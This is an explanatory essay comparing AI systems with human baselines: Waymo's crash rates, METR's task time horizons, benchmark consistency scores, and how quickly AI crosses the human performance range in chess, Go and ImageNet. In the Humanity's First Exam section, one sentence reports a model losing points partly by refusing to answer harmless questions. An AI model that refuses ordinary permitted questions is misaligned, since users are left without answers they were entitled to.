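Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, its rate is 95% below the benchmark. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same cities and leaves out freeways. Waymo raises it to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal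 estimate. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

That benchmark varies a great deal by place. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Driving skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since San Francisco's streets are more crowded and reporting may differ too. A car with three injury crashes per million miles would do better than the human average in San Francisco but worse in Phoenix. Waymo's rates, 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, are below both human benchmarks.

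The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

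Most of the work in that study went into making the two sets of crashes comparable. Self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The institute's researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Without this step, the self-driving cars would have looked far more dangerous, and the 68% figure would change if the researchers had a different idea of what is reasonable. Injury crashes require less of this judgement, and the institute's figure for them, 81%, is very close to Waymo's 82%.

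The average human driver could also be a weak baseline because people in newer cars have help from automatic braking and similar aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against people driving the newest cars. It had 90% fewer injury claims than they did, compared with 92% fewer than the driving population as a whole, and 86% fewer property damage claims, compared with 88%.

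A stricter comparison excludes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo's engineers built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always has their eyes on the danger. The simulated driver responds by braking or swerving when another road user does something surprising, and it reacts faster when the surprise is sudden, as people do in recordings of ordinary driving.

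Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) compares a model of an attentive human driver with Waymo's driving system in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, either the model or Waymo's system had to respond to a danger created by another road user. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's system.

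Waymo tests its cars against a model of a driver who never looks away from the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) says that this level of performance "does not exist in the current human driving population", because everyone looks away sometimes. The program also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, which no real driver can do. To pass, Waymo's cars must match the model across groups of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario.

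Waymo's lead over the attentive driver looks much smaller than its lead over the average one. The two leads can't be compared directly, because the first comes from simulated fatal crashes and the second from all injury crashes on real roads. Waymo also designed the attentive-driver model, ran the test itself and used software that is now four years old. Still, a smaller lead over the attentive driver makes sense. If inattention and drinking cause much of the average driver's crash rate, an AI gains a large part of its advantage by never being drunk or distracted.

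British law uses a third reference driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must frame its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law commissions that did the preparatory work for the Act considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver.

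The British government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), ranks the careful and competent driver above the average one, but reports that no clear definition emerged when the government asked for evidence. Both the respondents and the draft describe the standard through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027.

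Nobody has a crash rate for the careful and competent driver, since police reports don't sort people that way, but a rough comparison is possible. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the average driver's in the places where it operates, so careful drivers would have to avoid more than 82% of the average driver's injury crashes to do better. If they avoided half, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. This is decent evidence that Waymo meets the British standard on American city streets, but it doesn't cover freeways, other companies or British roads.

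### How METR measures programmers

Human baselines for driving and transcription measure how often people make mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to complete a task. METR uses these times to estimate an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

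METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2.33 hours, because the slowest time raises it more.

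Next, the AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7. Its chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. It has an 80% chance on a task about a quarter as long as the horizon, or half an hour.

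The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR's recent estimates are high and very uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for that model's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that already looked too low.

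The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January to try to fix this. In May it added the model Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing quickly and had become harder to measure. Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

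Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

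### Whose hours are they?

METR's testers are skilled but new to the task. In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software repository's maintainers to resolve the same issues. Much of that gap is probably due to the maintainers' knowledge of the code. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that someone who already knows the project would be faster.

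General skill also makes a difference. In a later METR post on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the testers.

Failed attempts are harder to account for. METR counts an AI's failures but leaves out the testers' failures when it calculates how long a task takes. If it also counted the testers' failures and fitted the same curve to their results, their 50% time horizon would be only about one hour. Taken literally, this would mean that Opus 4.5 had surpassed experienced professionals, with a time horizon several times as long as theirs.

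METR distrusts that figure because its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the task. According to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re, they gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. The paper's AI systems had no time limit. A tester who gave up on a tedious task after 90 minutes might well have finished it as part of a job, and anyone who needed ten hours would be counted as failing. METR's objection is convincing, but some testers must have failed because the task was too hard for them, and leaving out every failure makes the testers look more capable than they were.

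A failed attempt can help estimate how long a task takes, even if the person could have finished with more time. If someone works for three hours without success, the task probably takes that person more than three hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the AI horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks the AI systems solved turned out to be longer than METR assumed.

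### How the reference person changes the date

These choices affect forecasts because people extrapolate METR's trend. Over the long run, the horizon has doubled about every seven months, but METR's author says that it grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is one doubling every three and a half months.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a horizon of ten hours, as measured with contractors, on a certain date. A maintainer who works ten times as fast would finish the same task in one hour. Measured in the maintainer's time, the AI's horizon on that date is only one hour, and it has to grow tenfold to reach ten. The delay is

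delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

where k is how many times faster the new reference person is. For k = 10, log₂(10) is 3.3 doublings, which takes 23 months if each doubling takes seven months and 13 months if it takes four.

| How much faster the reference person is | Doublings | Delay at seven months per doubling | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 1.2 | 8 months | 5 months |
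| 5 times | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 18 times | 4.2 | 29 months | 17 months |

The first row roughly matches the ordinary differences between METR's testers. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The other rows cover the range that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. Failed attempts matter much less, because raising the horizons by 28–47% brings the date forward by two and a half to four months at the slower pace.

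The delay in the table is probably too long, because the AI is also new to the code. If it could study a project for months, as the maintainers have, some of their advantage would disappear. How much depends on how well the AI learns from that experience, which a time horizon doesn't measure. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but Fithian's results suggest that progress is easier on some parts of the scale than on others.

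Estimates of the rate of AI progress are far more reliable than estimates of its level. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, each AI's horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look too short. Cotra notes that human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. If METR's guesses are too high, recent progress has been slower than the graph shows.

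### What most benchmark reports leave out

METR, IBM and Microsoft published enough detail for others to debate their methods, but many developers don't. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI, and they consider this a particular problem for claims that a model is "superhuman".

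Their review covers how researchers design, run and report baselines, and it describes weaknesses also seen in the cases above. A sample may be small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit. People and AI may get different instructions, or only one side may have a calculator, a search engine or the rest of the conversation. Researchers often give the human score as a single number without a margin of error. A reader who sees "human: 90%" can't tell whether a model at 92% has outperformed people in general or only the five graduate students who took the test.

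*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test how well AI interprets images. Only 49 include a human baseline, and 47 of those give a score. Only one states a time limit for the people tested, and only one other gives their screen resolution. Both can determine whether a person notices a small detail in a picture. Without a stated time limit, readers can't tell whether the human score reflects a glance or ten minutes of careful study.

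Reporting more details wouldn't settle which baseline is right. IBM and Microsoft both documented their methods and still disagreed about parity, but their readers could see why they disagreed and choose the figure that fitted their purpose.

### Right on average and right every time

Employers care about which tasks a model can complete reliably, and even a carefully measured average doesn't show this. According to METR's page, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the first group if they could tell in advance which tasks were in it. METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon, so it doesn't publish one.

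*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on much easier questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions, and gave each question to each model six times.

Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. For a question that the model got right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

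C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from the c correct ones. A model that is right five times out of six has an average accuracy of 83% on that question, but its score for consistency is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the score for the family.

The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16 to the same question. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Its strict score would have been only about 70% if its errors were spread randomly, but they are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points lower than Astra on a single try and 29.4 points lower on the strict score, partly because it refused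 to answer some harmless questions.

The human baseline covers only the first kind of score. Four people attempted the original question in each family once, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the average accuracy of the leading models. The models' lead is more impressive because both criteria for selecting questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people solved it and at least one of the AI models they tried while writing the test had failed it. Before filtering for human success, people were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 original questions.

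Nobody asked the same person to answer 16 related questions, so it is unknown how people would do on the strict score. All four people solved 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%, but that measures agreement between four people rather than the consistency of one. A person who made random slips at the average rate would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since some are more careful than others and slips are more common on some questions. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that AI models are less consistent than their average accuracy suggests, but not that they are less consistent than people.

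People and the models made clearly different errors. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, though people found both easy. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An employer could therefore have a person check the AI's work, because the person would be good at spotting the mistakes the AI is most likely to make.

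## How wide the human range is and how quickly AI crosses it

The human range is the span from weak to best human performance on a task. It looks tiny for the three checked transcripts that IBM bought, which had error rates within half a percentage point of each other, and enormous for METR's contractors, who took up to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Forecasters care about the range because it affects the crossing time, which is how long AI takes to progress from the bottom of the range to the top. If crossing takes forty years, mediocre AI workers will be around for most of a career, but if it takes a week, nobody will see a mediocre AI worker before one that outperforms everyone.

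### Wechsler's small ratios

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, published *The Range of Human Capacities*, in which he tried to measure how much people differ. According to a review by Stephenson (1936), Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he took the figures for the 2nd and 999th person in every thousand and divided the larger by the smaller. Leaving out the first and last person reduced the effect of freak results.

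| Measurement | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small and tend to rise with the complexity of the ability. Wechsler inferred that people differ much less than most of us think. He thought that even a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this slight advantage leads to vast differences in what the two produce.

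Stephenson accepted this for bodies but doubted that it held for minds. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants a year, and the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He wrote that the ratio could reach the hundreds with a wider range of people. The test limited the time for each question, so the weakest people rarely finished one and scored close to zero, and dividing by a score that low can give almost any ratio.

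Ratios are also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which some of Wechsler's scales lack. If one person's temperature is 4% higher than another's in degrees Celsius, it is only about 0.5% higher when measured from absolute zero. Modern IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 by convention. The ratio between IQs of 138 and 60 is 2.3, but on a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 753 and 233, a ratio of 3.2. We can therefore learn something about the human range from Wechsler's figures for jumping and card sorting, but very little from his figure for IQ.

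### Differences in output at work

Employers can often count workers' output, which has a true zero. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, calculated the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the average for each kind of job. They corrected for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between workers. They also corrected for the narrowed range of people in the data, which hides some of the differences because employers have already turned away many of the applicants who would have done badly.

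*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) explains that if output follows a normal distribution, a worker one standard deviation above average is at the 84th percentile, and a worker one standard deviation below is at the 16th. The last column gives the ratio of the first worker's output to the second's.

| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation | Output at the 16th percentile | Output at the 84th percentile | Ratio |
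|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (unskilled and semi-skilled) | 19% | 81 | 119 | 1.5 |
| Medium (skilled) | 32% | 68 | 132 | 1.9 |
| High (managerial and professional) | 48% | 52 | 148 | 2.8 |

Average output is 100 in each row. Sales jobs, which the table leaves out, vary considerably more.

These ratios look like Wechsler's, but they compare good workers with poor ones, while his compare the extremes. Wechsler's 2nd and 999th people are each about 2.9 standard deviations from the average. At that distance, the ratio for low-complexity jobs is about 3.5. For professional jobs the ratio is meaningless, because the worst worker's output would be negative (minus 39). Some professionals probably cost their employers more than they produce, but a normal curve isn't reliable that far from the average.

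*How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a research review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, covers many more kinds of output and measures spread by the share of total output that comes from the top performers. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. Science, book sales and start-ups are much less equal. In one sample of companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator, about 1% of the founders held 80% of the equity.

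People's results can differ widely even when their abilities don't. Popular authors gain readers because they are already popular, and scientists cite papers that others have cited. Luck can produce the same pattern, as in a lottery, where results are extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance. 80,000 Hours still finds some predictable differences in science, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict how much people publish later.

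Small differences also compound when output depends on several abilities multiplied together. Suppose a job needs four abilities, and the 2nd-best person in a thousand is 2.5 times as good as the 999th on each. If the abilities are unrelated and each follows a log-normal distribution (a skewed bell curve common in this kind of data), the corresponding ratio for output is 2.5 raised to the square root of 4, or about 6. If people rank in the same order on all four, the ratio is 2.5⁴, or about 39. Small differences also compound over long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake, compared with 5% for someone who is right 97% of the time.

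This makes Wechsler's position fairly plausible. People can differ by a factor of two or three on simple abilities and by far more in what they achieve.

### The tenfold programmer

The best-known claim that the human range is wide concerns programmers. According to The Computer Boys, a website on the history of computing, it goes back to a 1968 study by Sackman and two colleagues. They set out to compare programmers working interactively with programmers working offline, but also found that the fastest person finished a debugging task 28 times faster than the slowest. A figure of ten to one soon became part of the industry's lore.

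In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference among equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) calls the original 28:1 figure both incorrect and misleading, and replaces it using a much larger set of working times.

Much of the dispute is about which programmers to compare. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses data from another study by Prechelt, in which people solved the same problem in seven programming languages. Among those who used Java, the fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest 63, a ratio of 17. The ratio is 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles (18.5 and 7.25 hours) and 3.7 between the 90th and 50th. Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones.

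That conclusion may have the comparison backwards. The percentiles appear to rank people by hours worked, so the person at the 90th percentile is slow. If so, the 3.7 figure means that a slow programmer takes 3.7 times as long as a typical one. Assuming all the figures describe the same Java users, the median time must lie between 7.25 and 18.5 hours. The fastest person was therefore at most five times as fast as the median, and the slowest took at least three times as long as the median and possibly almost nine times as long.

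The same person can also be fast on one task and slow on the next. Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) mentions a small study by Curtis in which individual developers varied a great deal in how long they took to fix different defects. When each programmer does only one task, this variation gets counted as part of the difference between people, which makes the range look wider than it is.

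Results from a real company suggest larger differences between programmers. Bryan's 2012 study covered nearly 200 programmers who worked on a single application over 12 years, and found that the most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest. The count depends on who got the easy tasks and who stayed at the company longest, so it doesn't measure skill alone. But an employer who pays for finished work would still see a tenfold difference, even if a controlled test of the same people showed a threefold one.

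### How the scale changes the width

Chess ratings show how misleading a single number for the width can be. The Elo system predicts a player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882.

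Dividing the two ratings gives 3.6, which would fit in Wechsler's table, but this ratio is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. For a gap of 2,082 points, the Elo formula predicts that a beginner would score about one point for every 160,000 of Carlsen's, but no one has played enough games to check this. A forecaster can't use either ratio to tell how hard it is to build a program that plays like Carlsen once there is one that plays like a beginner.

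The size of the gap between two people also depends on whether you compare their accuracy or their error rates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, AI Impacts compared an untrained person who was right 81% of the time with a trained one who was right 94.9% of the time. The trained person was only 1.17 times as accurate, but the untrained person made 3.7 times as many mistakes. A hospital choosing between two ways of reading scans would care about the ratio of mistakes.

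AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* proposes measuring the width of the human range by development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine at each level. Forecasters need this measure, but nobody has units for it. People who argue that the range is narrow in this sense have relied on the similarity of human brains, while those who argue that it is wide have mostly relied on how long AI took to cross it.

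### From similar brains to fast progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, argued in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the human range is narrow. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer scale that places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right.

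The argument that grew out of this drawing has three steps.

Human brains are nearly alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genetic differences make only minor adjustments to the same design. Both differ far more from a chimp than from each other. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts this part of the argument.

The similarity of human brains is supposed to mean that the human range is small. Yudkowsky has compared differences in IQ to height differences of a few millimetres among giants. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky replies in his essay that the right-hand end belongs to things like a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that science fiction is no evidence, but adds that evolution shaped human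 brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so even Einstein was doing physics with a brain poorly suited to it. This is a good reason to think that there is plenty of room above Einstein, but it doesn't show how far below him the rest of us are.

The last step in the argument is the claim that AI will cross a small range quickly. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't make this claim, though many readers did. Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) states it in full in order to reject it. In the argument she rejects, AI crosses the human range "in a blink", without spending years at the level of a competent employee who never gets promoted. Scott Alexander attached dates to the claim in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI matches a chimp in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

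### Broken rocket cars

Grace's reply accepts that human brains are similar but denies that AI must therefore move quickly from the lowest human performance to the highest. It compares people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. If the slow ones are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks, a new car built from scratch won't soon match the fastest just because it has caught up with the slowest. Repairing a broken rocket car might take an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. The new car has none of that work behind it and could need two more centuries of engineering.

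A weak human thinker might have a brilliantly designed brain with some damage, whereas an AI with the same score would have a poor design that works perfectly. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines surpassed dead people long ago without then quickly surpassing living ones.

Evolution supplies the damage. Every generation of children has new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, the average number of harmful mutations per person settles at

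average number = U / s

where U is the number of new harmful mutations per child and s is the share of reproductive success that each one costs. If U is 1 and s is 1%, the average person has 100 of them, and chance alone gives about two-thirds of people between 90 and 110. If some of these mutations impair thinking, people will vary in intelligence. The difficulty of designing a better brain appears nowhere in the formula, so people would vary in this way whether improving the design was easy or nearly impossible.

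In the mutational load argument, AI Impacts compares a mutation to breaking a random part of a machine. This often makes the machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Grace allows that human variation would be informative about AI if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly smarter brain.

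The argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing without giving any reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts lists discoveries that would be more informative. For example, finding that people become much smarter when they spend more energy on thinking would suggest that more computing power would also help an AI a lot.

Alexander accepted that mutations might explain why people differ, but he still thought the gap between a mouse and an average person had to be immensely larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. The historical record changed his mind about the speed of progress.

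### Five measured crossings

AI Impacts has measured how long AI took on five tasks to go from roughly the level of a novice to that of a champion or trained expert.

| Task | Years from first attempt to bottom of range | Bottom of range | Top of range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: a program rated 2902 | About 49 years |
| Go | Under 19 | Before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
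| English draughts (checkers) | About 4, at most 10 | About 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the champion | About 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | 1998: bots that can beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Over 14 | 2012: a program beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained annotator | 3 years |

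Several of these dates are uncertain. The chess program's 1957 rating comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. The end date depends on what counts as the top of the human range. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a higher rating than any person has ever had. Using 1997 instead would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

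AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that AI reached beginner level in 1956, partly from a demonstration to IBM's shareholders that reportedly raised the share price. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who had pancreatic cancer and withdrew from their 1994 match after six draws.

AlphaStar didn't reach the top of the human range. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ranks its opponent about 13th on the 2018 professional circuit and notes that the program looks less impressive if it is limited to giving commands at human speed. The starting date for the crossing is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots, and it refers to the first StarCraft game, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

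How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends heavily on the starting point. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that AI took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion level. Measured from professional level, the crossing took only six months. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. Alexander had used this example to support Yudkowsky before he read Grace's figures.

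The three-year crossing on ImageNet has the weakest human baselines. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the range at the median of five people, who scored between 74% and 89%, and the top at the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. Nobody competes at labelling pictures, so the best human labeller hasn't been identified, and the true human range must be wider. Starting from the worst of the five wouldn't add much time. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, slightly worse than that person's 26%, so the crossing would still have taken less than five years.

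Chess programs show no sign of having stalled at the level of the best human player or sped up after passing it. The best program gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006. From 2006 to July 2020 the best program's rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Ratings from such different periods aren't strictly comparable.

### Why were the games so slow?

The table's second column suggests why the crossing times differ. Chess and StarCraft programs played as well as a beginner almost as soon as people started writing them, then took decades to reach the top human level. Image classification programs, by contrast, took more than 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

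One theory in Alexander's post fits this pattern. It holds that the human brain evolved to see and move, and can play chess only in an indirect and inefficient way. He compares it to a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow however good the computer is. Almost any adult is already excellent at recognizing a cat, but a beginner at chess may play almost as badly as possible, which leaves the whole range of skill between the beginner and the champion.

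Alexander rejected this theory because driving uses the abilities we evolved, yet AI didn't cross the human range quickly there. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Waymo's injury crash rate is now far below the average driver's, so the cars did cross much of the range, but they took many years. Five tasks and one exception aren't enough to establish a rule. Still, games may be the slowest kind of case, which matters when using the board games to predict AI's progress at, say, understanding speech. AI Impacts warns that its best evidence comes from games.

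AI may also land in the human range only on average, because it is much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others. A self-driving car with superhuman reflexes that drives very badly on ice may have about as many accidents as a human driver. Alexander thought this was true but not a full explanation, because it would be a strange coincidence for very good and very bad abilities to average out to a human level so often.

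He ended up favouring a theory in which the human range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a "zoological IQ" scale, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI starts from zero and gains four points a year, it matches a chimp after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein thirty-seven and a half years after that. Mutations could create such a wide range among people because they can lower human intelligence a long way before it reaches a chimp's level.

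The biological evidence for this is thin and again depends on the scale. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The gap between people and chimps is larger than the gap between chimps and mice if you subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if you divide (3 against 5). Slate Star Codex also cites brain volumes of 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and 275 to 500 in chimps. The largest and smallest human brains in that sample differ by about as much as the smallest one differs from a chimp's. However, brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, as Alexander himself says.

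Alexander's theory implies that AI could cross the human range quickly even if that range is wide. If evolution got from chimps to Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In September 2025 someone wrote on X that the drawing with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and blamed this partly on youthful idealism. He later clarified that he meant AI had taken longer than he expected to go from apparently village-idiot level to apparently Einstein level. He still held his view about the vast space above Einstein.

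He also countered that the crossing so far had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history (about five years and three months), and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won a bet with his peers on the subject.

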